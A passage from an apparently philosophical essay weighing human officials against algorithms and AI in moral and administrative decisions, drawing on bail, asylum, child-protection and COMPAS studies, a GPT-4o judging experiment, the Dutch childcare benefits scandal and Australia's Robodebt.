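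The Catholic Church has reached a related position on religious grounds. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, not on any skill, so a more capable machine would be no closer to having it. Comparing machines with human beings, the note holds that only the human is "truly a moral agent". It quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a technical choice, while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Weizenbaum drew nearly the same distinction but swapped the terms, using "decide" for what computers do and "choose" for what people do.

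The note is firmest about medicine, saying that treatment decisions should never be delegated to AI. On social and economic decisions, it urges caution about algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour and says that algorithms must not exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". It allows AI to help people decide, provided that humans keep the ultimate responsibility. The Vatican's later *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal papal letter, concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour.

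If recovering the £840 would be unreasonable, Dunne can claim the waiver as a matter of fairness and doesn't have to hope for anyone's mercy. Many claimants would prefer that. If mercy means letting someone off what they justly owe, it plausibly has to come from someone who could have refused and who cares about the person being let off. A machine could cancel the debt, but it couldn't be merciful. The Vatican's point has more force in the case of a prisoner who admits that his sentence was fair and asks to go home early, because mercy better describes what he is asking for.

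### Tired officials and correct machines

An obvious reply to both arguments is that officials often don't do what these philosophers ask of machines. The official on her fortieth file meets neither Smith's standard of caring nor theirs. If a decision is justified only when somebody bears its weight, many human decisions are already unjustified.

Susienka can accept this. She says that life-changing decisions "ought not leave us cold", so she would count the indifferent official as a failure. She could also borrow the reply about sociopathic soldiers and say that employing some indifferent staff is different from making indifference a policy. That is reasonable, but an office that gives each official forty files a day has chosen that workload and can foresee its effect on them. If the office is unwilling to hire enough people to give each file real attention, both its options involve a policy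 of indifference, and it can't cite respect for Dunne as its reason for rejecting the machine.

Susienka might instead say that an official can bear the weight of a decision without feeling anything, as long as they take ownership of it. That standard may be too easy to meet, since a manager could sign every letter the model produced and promise to answer for each. Susienka doubts that a human who merely approves a system's output will take full responsibility for it, though whether review can be better than that is a separate question. Ownership without attention seems to give Dunne little more than a signature.

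Another reply is to compare two women who are both entitled to a waiver. A kind official listens to everything the first woman says and worries about her case overnight, but wrongly refuses the waiver, so she has to find £840. A machine correctly grants the second woman hers. Although the first woman received recognition, it would be hard to tell her that she was better off than the second.

This doesn't prove that recognition is worthless, only that it can matter less than the right answer. How much less can be put into a simple formula. Let *h* be the harm of wrongly recovering a debt, and let *w* be the moral cost of having no person decide, which every claimant bears even when the answer is right. If officials wrongly recover a share e_H of debts and the machine a share e_M, the machine does better overall when

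(e_H − e_M) × h > w.

When the error rates are the same, as in the fourth premise, the left side is zero and any moral loss from having the machine decide favours the official. Now suppose, with invented figures, that officials wrongly recover 8 per cent of debts and the machine 3 per cent. For every thousand claimants, the machine spares 50 a wrongful demand but leaves all thousand without a human decision. The official is the better choice only if *w* is more than a twentieth of *h*. If the harm were simply the £840, a human decision would need to be worth more than £42 to each claimant.

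Some people will object to weighing respect against mistakes, and anyone who thinks Dunne has an absolute right to a human decision should reject the formula entirely. Purves and his co-authors can't easily do so, because they say that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection. Susienka can't easily do so either, given her concessions. They could still argue that *w* is large, and it would surely be much larger for a life sentence than for a small debt. But *h* is larger for a life sentence too. Higher stakes therefore don't automatically strengthen the case for a human decision, since they also make a human's mistake worse for the person it affects.

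### A machine that could bear it

If machines lack the right reasons and can't bear moral weight, engineers might one day try to build some without these limitations. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that this would replace one problem with another. A robot without consciousness may lack capacities that people depend on in moral decisions, such as empathy. A robot with a rich enough mind might have them, but it might also have moral standing, and we would have created it to do our bidding. Jenkins and Purves expect serious difficulties in getting machines to make moral decisions reliably in either case.

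If a machine really were troubled by Dunne's file, the office would presumably want it to be troubled by thousands of files a day, without pay or the option of resigning. An official who finds the work unbearable can leave. Survey figures suggest the public hasn't resolved this tension. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans said sentient AIs would deserve respectful treatment, while 85 per cent said AIs should remain subservient to humans.

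Semler's account of moral agency offers a possible way between the two. Semler argues that a moral agent doesn't need consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience. If so, a future machine might understand and act on moral reasons without being able to suffer from the work. It would meet the objection about right reasons, and arguably nobody would be exploiting it. But Semler also thinks that such a machine couldn't fill certain roles in the moral community because it lacked consciousness, and bearing the weight of sentencing someone may well be one of them. Susienka goes further and questions whether we should hand over these responsibilities even to a machine that could bear them, because it wouldn't have the obligations to us that we have to one another.

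### Do people mind?

Psychologists have found that many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Bigman (2018) investigated this aversion and looked for ways to reduce it. A common explanation is that people think morality requires a human mind, with compassion and an awareness of what is at stake. They also want somebody they can question and hold responsible when things go wrong.

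The aversion depends on the decision. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which people viewed AI more favourably for settling refugees and for welfare-to-work programmes than for parole. They also surveyed 589 people in the United States, a sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, including letting it determine criminal sentences, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings for the items ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Differences between the items accounted for 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, which suggests a fair amount of agreement about which uses are worse.

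The participants also marked whether each item was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted average acceptability very accurately. Reduced accountability is close to one of Susienka's concerns, and unnaturalness might express a vaguer version of another. But risk and benefit are about results. Someone who rejects AI sentencing because it seems risky might change their mind about a system that was as good as the best judge. So we can't tell from ratings like these how many people would still object if accuracy were no longer in question.

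People can even prefer the machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more positively than humans when its job was to uphold moral rules that others had already settled, without any discretion. This was apparently because people suspected the humans, but not the AI, of ulterior motives. Having no motives counts as an advantage here, which is nearly the reverse of the argument about soldiers. The two are compatible, because a machine with no motives can't be like the racist, even if it resembles the sociopath. However, the research was about consumers and companies, and about enforcing clear rules. We may be able to infer from it how people would feel about a machine that calculated Dunne's overpayment, but much less about one that decided whether to forgive it.

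Even perfect knowledge of these attitudes wouldn't settle whether automated decisions are wrong. As Sparrow points out, majorities have accepted slavery, and people's views of AI may change for reasons unrelated to ethics. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more personal experience of AI accepted more uses of it. They may have learned something, or merely got used to it. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She treats this as a symptom of lost trust between people and says it should make us ask how we got here.

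Attitudes matter in two ways. First, if Dunne would feel humiliated by a machine's verdict, that is a harm the office should count. Second, what expresses respect depends partly on convention, as with taking off a hat in church. An automated decision would be insulting in a society where everyone took it as a sign that the claimant wasn't worth an official's time, but it might not be where people saw it as protection against a prejudiced official. Susienka can reply that some treatment is degrading even when nobody notices, but she would need an argument that doesn't depend on what the treatment communicates.

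The office could avoid some of this by asking Dunne whether she wants a human to decide. If the right to a human decision belongs to her, she should be able to give it up. Susienka, who is willing to let people have AI judges, would probably agree. Dunne couldn't give up other citizens' interest in having humans make such decisions, but one waiver would hardly affect that interest. Before choosing, she would probably want to know how often the officials and the machine each get cases like hers wrong.

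## Do human officials judge better than machines?

Those error rates would be hard to produce for waivers like Dunne's, because nobody has a list of the correct answers. Researchers have come closer to producing them for asylum courts, bail hearings and child-protection offices. Each study measures only part of a decision, but has the advantage of comparing software with the officials who actually do the work, rather than with an ideal judge who reads every file closely and weighs it wisely.

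### The luck of the draw

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a court, also differed. In one region, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it in up to 68 per cent of their Chinese cases.

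Wide gaps between judges' asylum grant rates have persisted. In San Francisco, the most generous judge granted 97.1 per cent of claims and the least generous 4.8 per cent, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a non-profit that collects court data. Courts say they assign cases at random. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that, if they do, judges on the same court who each decide a hundred cases or more should get roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims. Some judges have specialised caseloads, which accounts for part of the difference.

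So much disagreement implies a great deal of error. Suppose the two Miami judges saw the same mix of Colombian claims, each claim had a right answer, and a share *t* of the applicants deserved asylum. The strict judge then decided at least |*t* − 0.05| of her cases wrongly, and the generous judge at least |0.88 − *t*| of his. These two shares add up to at least 0.83 whatever *t* is, so the judges' average error rate was at least 41.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. These two judges are an extreme pair. Someone who thinks many claims are hard choices in Chang's sense could also deny that each has a right answer, but that would be an odd way to defend a system that may send people back to persecution.

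It is also worrying if a statistician can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case, because the judge may be indifferent to the facts that come out at the hearing. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* illustrates this idea with half a million asylum decisions.

### Who will come back to court?

Researchers can check bail decisions against what defendants did next. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that if software ranked defendants by risk, courts could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

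In the New York figures, a "crime" is a missed court date, because New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers also found reductions in other offences, including violent ones.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained software on each person's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. But nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Their working paper describes two ways of dealing with this problem.

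The first method relies on defendants getting whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers began with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose later behaviour is on record. Compared with these judges, stricter ones jailed a share of defendants that was 13 percentage points higher and reduced crime by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed the riskiest defendants first, as ranked by the software, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising that share only 6.3 points. The researchers did not have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because they only considered jailing more of the people whom a judge had released.

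The headline figures depend on the second method because they involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that each jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This would make the software look better than it is if judges had noticed something worrying about the people they jailed, such as a threat muttered in court. But the results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have noticed.

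The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted would have worked better than the judges' actual decisions. So whatever influenced the judges beyond the recorded facts, perhaps their mood or an impression of the defendant's clothes, made their predictions worse on average. This is a problem for the view that human judgment is valuable because people notice what the file leaves out.

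All of this evidence concerns prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors chose bail because the law made it depend on a prediction, and they say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* also contrasts bail with sentencing, which it describes as partly a balance between retribution and mercy. Even for bail, the software only ranks people by risk. It doesn't determine how much risk should lead to detention or whether anyone deserves to be detained. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the common assumption that a system built to predict facts is therefore suited to supporting judgments about what should happen.

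### Judges who overrule the score

Kleinberg and his co-authors imagined courts using their software as an aid that judges could overrule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when judges overrule an algorithm. Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode about 18 per cent of recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

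A judge might overrule the software because she is more lenient, or because she thinks its score for this defendant is wrong. To separate these two reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 per cent with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. For defendants who had been jailed, they based the estimate on similar defendants released by more lenient judges.

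By this measure, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software. Nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by overruling it at random. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release. Some judges therefore see relevant things that the score leaves out, but defendants can't choose their judge.

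The judges in the study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The study tested the judgment that defendants in that city were getting, though a critic of automation can fairly say that this judgment was hurried and that a judge who met the defendant properly might do better.

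Some judges' motives also changed near elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct among defendants had hardly changed.

### Which families to investigate

Officials who overrule a machine's score may do worse than the score alone but still better than officials who have no score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested the value of having a score in a randomised trial at an American child-protection office, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about six social workers at the office decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the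 authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of these decisions.

Children whose teams had access to the score had 29 per cent fewer hospital stays for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Gaps in harm between groups, such as richer and poorer children, fell by half. Teams without the score tended to investigate Black children even when their predicted risk was low, while teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children.

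Seeing the scores did not lead the teams to investigate more of the children with high scores, so obedience to the software does not explain these results. Notes from their discussions suggest that, because the score already summarised the family's history, the teams could concentrate on the new allegation and on details such as which adult had custody. In Brian Cantwell Smith's terms, the software did some of the reckoning and left people more time for judgment.

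The trial did not test software deciding alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could do at best, and the teams with the score compared favourably with that estimate, though it is imprecise. They also estimate that relying on the software alone would have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. The trial was part of a research programme whose leaders include the tool's developer, so an independent replication would be useful. Evidence on a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more mixed. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) showed smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

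The number of injured children is a better measure of whether a decision was good than the number of missed court dates, but it doesn't account for how an investigation affects a family that has done nothing wrong.

### Two measures of fairness

The best-known dispute about a risk score concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those not charged with a new crime over the next two years, about 45 per cent of Black defendants and about 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar proportions of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

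Both claims can be true. For example, in one invented group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and the score flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend. In a second group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and the score flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend. In each group, 60 per cent of the people the score flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40 per cent), compared with 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent).

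In general, let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

Suppose a risk score's flags are correct equally often for two groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the score must wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one group than in the other, unless it flags nobody wrongly or catches nobody. A designer can equalise the rates of wrongful flagging only by giving up one of the other two equalities. A human judge faces the same conflict, even if she doesn't know it. Deciding which equality matters most is a moral choice, made harder because police may arrest one group more readily than the other for the same behaviour.

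COMPAS is also less accurate than its wide use might suggest. Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online, most with little or no expertise in criminal justice, to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives the participants' overall accuracy as 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

### Sympathy and precedent

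Judges also have to decide what the law requires, and a language model can attempt that too. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on federal judges. The experiment concerned an appeal in a war crimes case, which was a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

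The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way. Sympathy, rather than precedent, influenced the 31 federal judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a "formalist judge".

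The experiment measured what influenced each group's decisions, and whether a given influence is desirable depends on the question before the court. A *Washington Post* commentary, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result reflects either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". If the appeal is about whether a conviction was legally sound, the defendant's likeability shouldn't matter, and the model did better. A judge who helps likeable defendants is also, in effect, harder on awkward ones.

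Dunne's case is different because the law tells the office to consider her circumstances. An official who treated her bereavement as a distraction would be misapplying the rule. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would make this mistake, since it may have ignored sympathy because sympathy was legally irrelevant. To find out, researchers would need to test it on a case in which the law makes hardship relevant. They should also test newer models and more judges, since 31 judges across four versions is only about eight per version.

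Sympathy may also help a judge notice that the law is unjust. A judge who keeps finding reasons to help a certain kind of defendant may be responding to a fault in the precedent that nobody has yet put into words. This is the more generous interpretation of the judges' behaviour, but the experiment can't distinguish it from favouritism.

Posner argued in a later lecture that language models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Some judges and scholars want to use the models more narrowly, as evidence of how ordinary people understand a legal text, hoping that rulings will then depend less on each judge's own choices. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen consider this a false promise.

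### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human officials can also apply rules too rigidly. The Dutch tax authority's benefits department pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. During the 2010s it accused thousands of parents of fraud, often over minor errors or missing paperwork, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros.

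The debts were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the department reclaimed the entire allowance. To use invented figures, if a nursery cost €12,000 a year and the state paid €10,000, parents who could prove they had paid only €1,800 of their €2,000 share might have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials could also deny an affordable repayment plan to parents they judged to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and some families lost their homes.

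From 2013 the department used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored applications for likely errors or fraud. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

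The software helped select whom officials would investigate, and it did so unjustly. But the all-or-nothing rule did not come from the software, and unlike Robodebt, the software did not calculate the debts. Officials did some of the worst things without it. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The Data Protection Authority also found that when officials suspected some Ghanaian nationals of fraud, they requested data on all Ghanaian claimants.

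Many parents appealed. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required full repayment regardless of hardship. In October 2019 it ruled that the same law allowed the department to consider a family's circumstances and reclaim less.

Some people inside the system saw the injustice. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the department, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

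The officials and judges involved had everything that Sparrow and DeVita think machines lack. They had grown up among other people, knew what it was like to be afraid, and were capable of remorse. For most of a decade, none of this protected the parents. Defenders of human judgment can point to Palmen's memo, which a program applying the rule would not have written, and to the judges, who eventually reconsidered. That is a real advantage, but it came too late for many families.

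The case doesn't show that a machine would have been fairer, either. A well-built program without the nationality indicator might have been less unjust in choosing whom to investigate. But if it had followed the courts' settled reading of the law, as GPT-4o followed precedent, it would have demanded the same €10,000 from the parents who couldn't account for €200.

### Is consistency a virtue?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the best-known defenders of algorithms in public decisions. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, defines "noise" as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. The asylum figures are an extreme example. A fixed algorithm removes this variation because, unlike many language models, it always gives the same answer to the same file.

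Sunstein argues in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) that algorithms can also avoid some human biases. The New York bail judges, for example, gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated some high-risk defendants as low-risk because the charge was minor, and some low-risk defendants as high-risk because it was serious. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can discriminate too, but thinks its trade-offs are easier to see than a judge's.

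Officials' decisions can also become more alike without any algorithm, as recently happened in the US immigration courts. Judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). With denials that high, it matters much less which judge an applicant gets. Over the previous two fiscal years, 279 judges had resigned or been fired, equal to about 38 per cent of the bench at the start of that period. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had become stricter.

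*US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced* (Singh, 2026) reports that the White House presented the change as replacing "activist judges". Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council thinks the change destroyed due process, and describes the earlier spread of grant rates as "what independent adjudication looks like". His description is too kind to a system in which the choice of judge could matter as much as it did in Miami, but he is right that variation can protect people from a government that wants only one answer. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors also wanted less variation, but they recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for judges.

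A single algorithm creates a similar danger even if nobody intends it. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision matters more when the same system makes it everywhere, because the people it rejects have nowhere else to go. Suppose each official wrongly refuses one claimant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who applied to two officials would have a one in a hundred chance of being wrongly refused by both. If a single system with the same error rate decided both applications and repeated its mistakes, the chance would be one in ten. The system would also repeatedly reject the same kinds of people, such as carers whose relatives died abroad and whose documents it can't read.

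Defenders can reply that a repeated mistake is easier to find and needs correcting only once, but whoever controls the system first has to recognise it as a mistake. The Dutch benefits department applied a single rule to everyone and received complaints about it for years. It went on reclaiming whole allowances because its leaders, and the judges who heard the appeals, thought the law required it.

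## Does speed count in favour when the question is moral?

The Dutch benefits department took most of a decade to change a harsh practice, and processing cases faster would have let it reclaim more allowances in that time. Governments still give speed as a main reason for automating decisions, as New Zealand's minister did when she cited efficiency.

One reply is that speed is a merit only in mechanical tasks. The sum of Dunne's payslips is the same however long the office takes to add them up, so the office may as well have it in a second. But thinking over whether to pursue her for the money is part of deciding that question well, and the same is true when a judge decides a sentence.

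Speed can make a purely mechanical task go wrong, and in some moral decisions delay causes most of the harm, so whether speed is an advantage doesn't depend simply on whether the question is moral.

### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity. Even in a task this mechanical, the factory's speed could ruin its owner. He may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

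Wiener accepted that people can in theory criticise a machine's actions, but he warned that their criticism may come long after it could do any good. A car may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and stop. An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but he can't stand up, because he gets no signals from them about his position. Likewise, a benefits office with full power to withdraw its demands may keep sending wrong ones for months because nobody there knows they are wrong.

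Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines should develop as fast as their performance. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, he warned, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He saw the danger in machines acting faster than people can understand them and intervene, rather than in speed itself. An office can therefore reduce the danger by correcting mistakes faster as well as by slowing the machine down.

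The pressure for speed is strongest in war, where an army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Ash Carter (2022) explains the policy on autonomous weapons that he established at the Pentagon in 2012, before he became US Secretary of Defense. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't mention a "man in the loop". Carter thinks requiring one would be infeasible, since the point of the machine is to act faster than people can. Most guided anti-aircraft missiles already steer themselves to the target using software that engineers designed and tested years earlier. He wants people to exercise judgment in other ways, such as by designing and checking systems carefully, and he would not let a commander excuse civilian deaths by saying that "the machine did it".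 This is persuasive for a missile in its last seconds of flight, but less so for choosing which building to bomb, when commanders may have hours and the hurry is partly of their own making. Wiener also worried that such machines would pursue the wrong purpose. He thought one that learned from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival.

### Patients in the corridor

DeVita, who thinks machines can't acquire the moral knowledge that high-stakes decisions need, discusses a case in which delay can kill. After a large pile-up, a hospital receives more injured people than its staff can treat at once, and physicians must quickly decide whom to treat first to save the most lives. He grants that software trained on past decisions could in principle show experts the risks of each option, "slashing decision time when every moment counts".

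But DeVita denies that the software could do the weighing itself, because he thinks the mixture of facts and values is too complex to compute. The software would have to account for each patient's injuries, medications, age and possible complications, then compare the patients with one another and with the hospital's available resources. Physicians also revise their conclusions as the scene changes.

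Deciding the order of treatment may be too complex for physicians as well. Emergency services prepare for accidents with many casualties by using triage rules that sort people into a few groups by signs such as breathing, pulse and response to simple commands, because nobody has time to compare every patient in full. So in a case that DeVita considers beyond a machine, people already rely on something close to a checklist. This doesn't prove that a machine should set the order, since a physician may notice a patient turning grey before any sensor does. But speed matters morally here, because a patient who dies waiting can't benefit from a wiser decision.

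*Bearing the Moral Weight* avoids this difficulty by setting urgent cases aside. But one of Susienka's examples is a patient refused cover for life-saving treatment. A judge can take another week over a sentence more easily than this patient can wait another week for an answer.

### What a faster office does with the time

"Speed" can mean a shorter wait for the person affected, more decisions per month, or less time deliberating on each one. The claim that moral questions need time is about deliberation, so it doesn't justify a long wait in a backlog, because nobody is thinking about the case for most of that wait.

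The harm done by waiting matters morally too. An asylum seeker may be apart from her children while she waits, as her witnesses move away and her memory of dates fades. A disabled man with no income may borrow to pay his rent, and a correct decision a year later won't undo all the harm the debt caused. Delay doesn't harm everyone equally, though. Someone with a weak asylum claim may gain from it, and Dunne keeps her £840 until the office asks for it.

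Time taken is a poor basis for comparing how carefully an official and a language model deliberate. An official who spends five minutes on a long file has probably skipped most of it, but a language model could process every page in that time. The model's speed isn't evidence of carelessness, and only testing can show whether it picks out what matters.

However, a delay leaves time for new evidence and second thoughts. While Dunne's file sits on a desk for a fortnight, a letter from her doctor may arrive, or the official may come to think she has been too harsh. A system that decides immediately can use only what is in the file that day. The office could get some of the benefit of a delay by giving Dunne a month to add to her file before the system runs, but she would then wait longer for a decision.

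Whether making more decisions each month helps depends on what the office uses them for, as two invented examples show. In the first, an asylum office has 10,000 claims waiting and no new ones arriving. Officials clear 1,000 a month, so they need ten months and the average applicant waits about five. They get 10 per cent of the claims wrong. An automated system clears all the claims in one month, which cuts the average wait to half a month, and gets 5 per cent wrong. An appeals body can hear 150 cases a month. To keep the sums simple, every error is a wrongful refusal, and everyone wrongly refused appeals but nobody else does.

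The officials make 100 errors a month, and the appeals body corrects them as they arise. The system makes 500 errors in one month, and the appeals body, which can correct 150 a month, needs about 3.3 months to clear them. Even the last of those 500 people gets the right answer before the average applicant would have heard from the officials. The system also makes half as many errors in total and saves applicants 45,000 months of waiting. Anyone who thinks each applicant is owed a human decision has to weigh that against an average of four and a half months of waiting.

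The second office recovers debts and relies on an appeals body of the same size. Its officials issue 1,000 demands a month, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and the appeals body corrects all 100. A system then issues 10,000 demands a month, of which 5 per cent are wrong. The error rate has halved, but there are now 500 wrong demands a month. The appeals body can correct only 150 of them, which leaves 350 uncorrected each month and 4,200 after a year.

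In general, if an office makes *N* decisions a month and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and an appeals body can correct *C* errors a month, the number of uncorrected errors grows each month by

*N* × *e* − *C*,

whenever this is above zero. With 10,000 demands and 150 corrections a month, the error rate would have to fall to 1.5 per cent for the appeals body to keep up. Alternatively, the office could limit itself to 3,000 demands a month, or spend some of the money it recovers on hearing more appeals.

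The asylum seekers were all going to get a decision, and the system gave them one sooner. The debt office used its speed to pursue 9,000 more people a month, none of whom had been waiting to hear from it. Most of them owe the money, and the public has a legitimate interest in getting it back. But people who owe nothing bear much of the burden of this extra recovery.

### Robodebt

Australia ran a scheme much like the second office, except that its method was also unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length from the overview of the final report, which calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

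Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. The tax office's figures came from employers and might give only a total for the whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these figures with the income people had reported. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

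A hypothetical student earned A$13,000 from July to December. From January to June she received a benefit and correctly reported no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by half of any earnings above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she owes A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600, when she owes nothing. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the department's data for the inquiry, had warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

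The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact figures.

Robodebt made claimants do this work. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to force people to respond online. If someone didn't reply, the department could raise a debt by averaging their yearly earnings and add a 10 per cent penalty. People who confirmed online that the yearly total was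 correct got no warning that the department would then average it.

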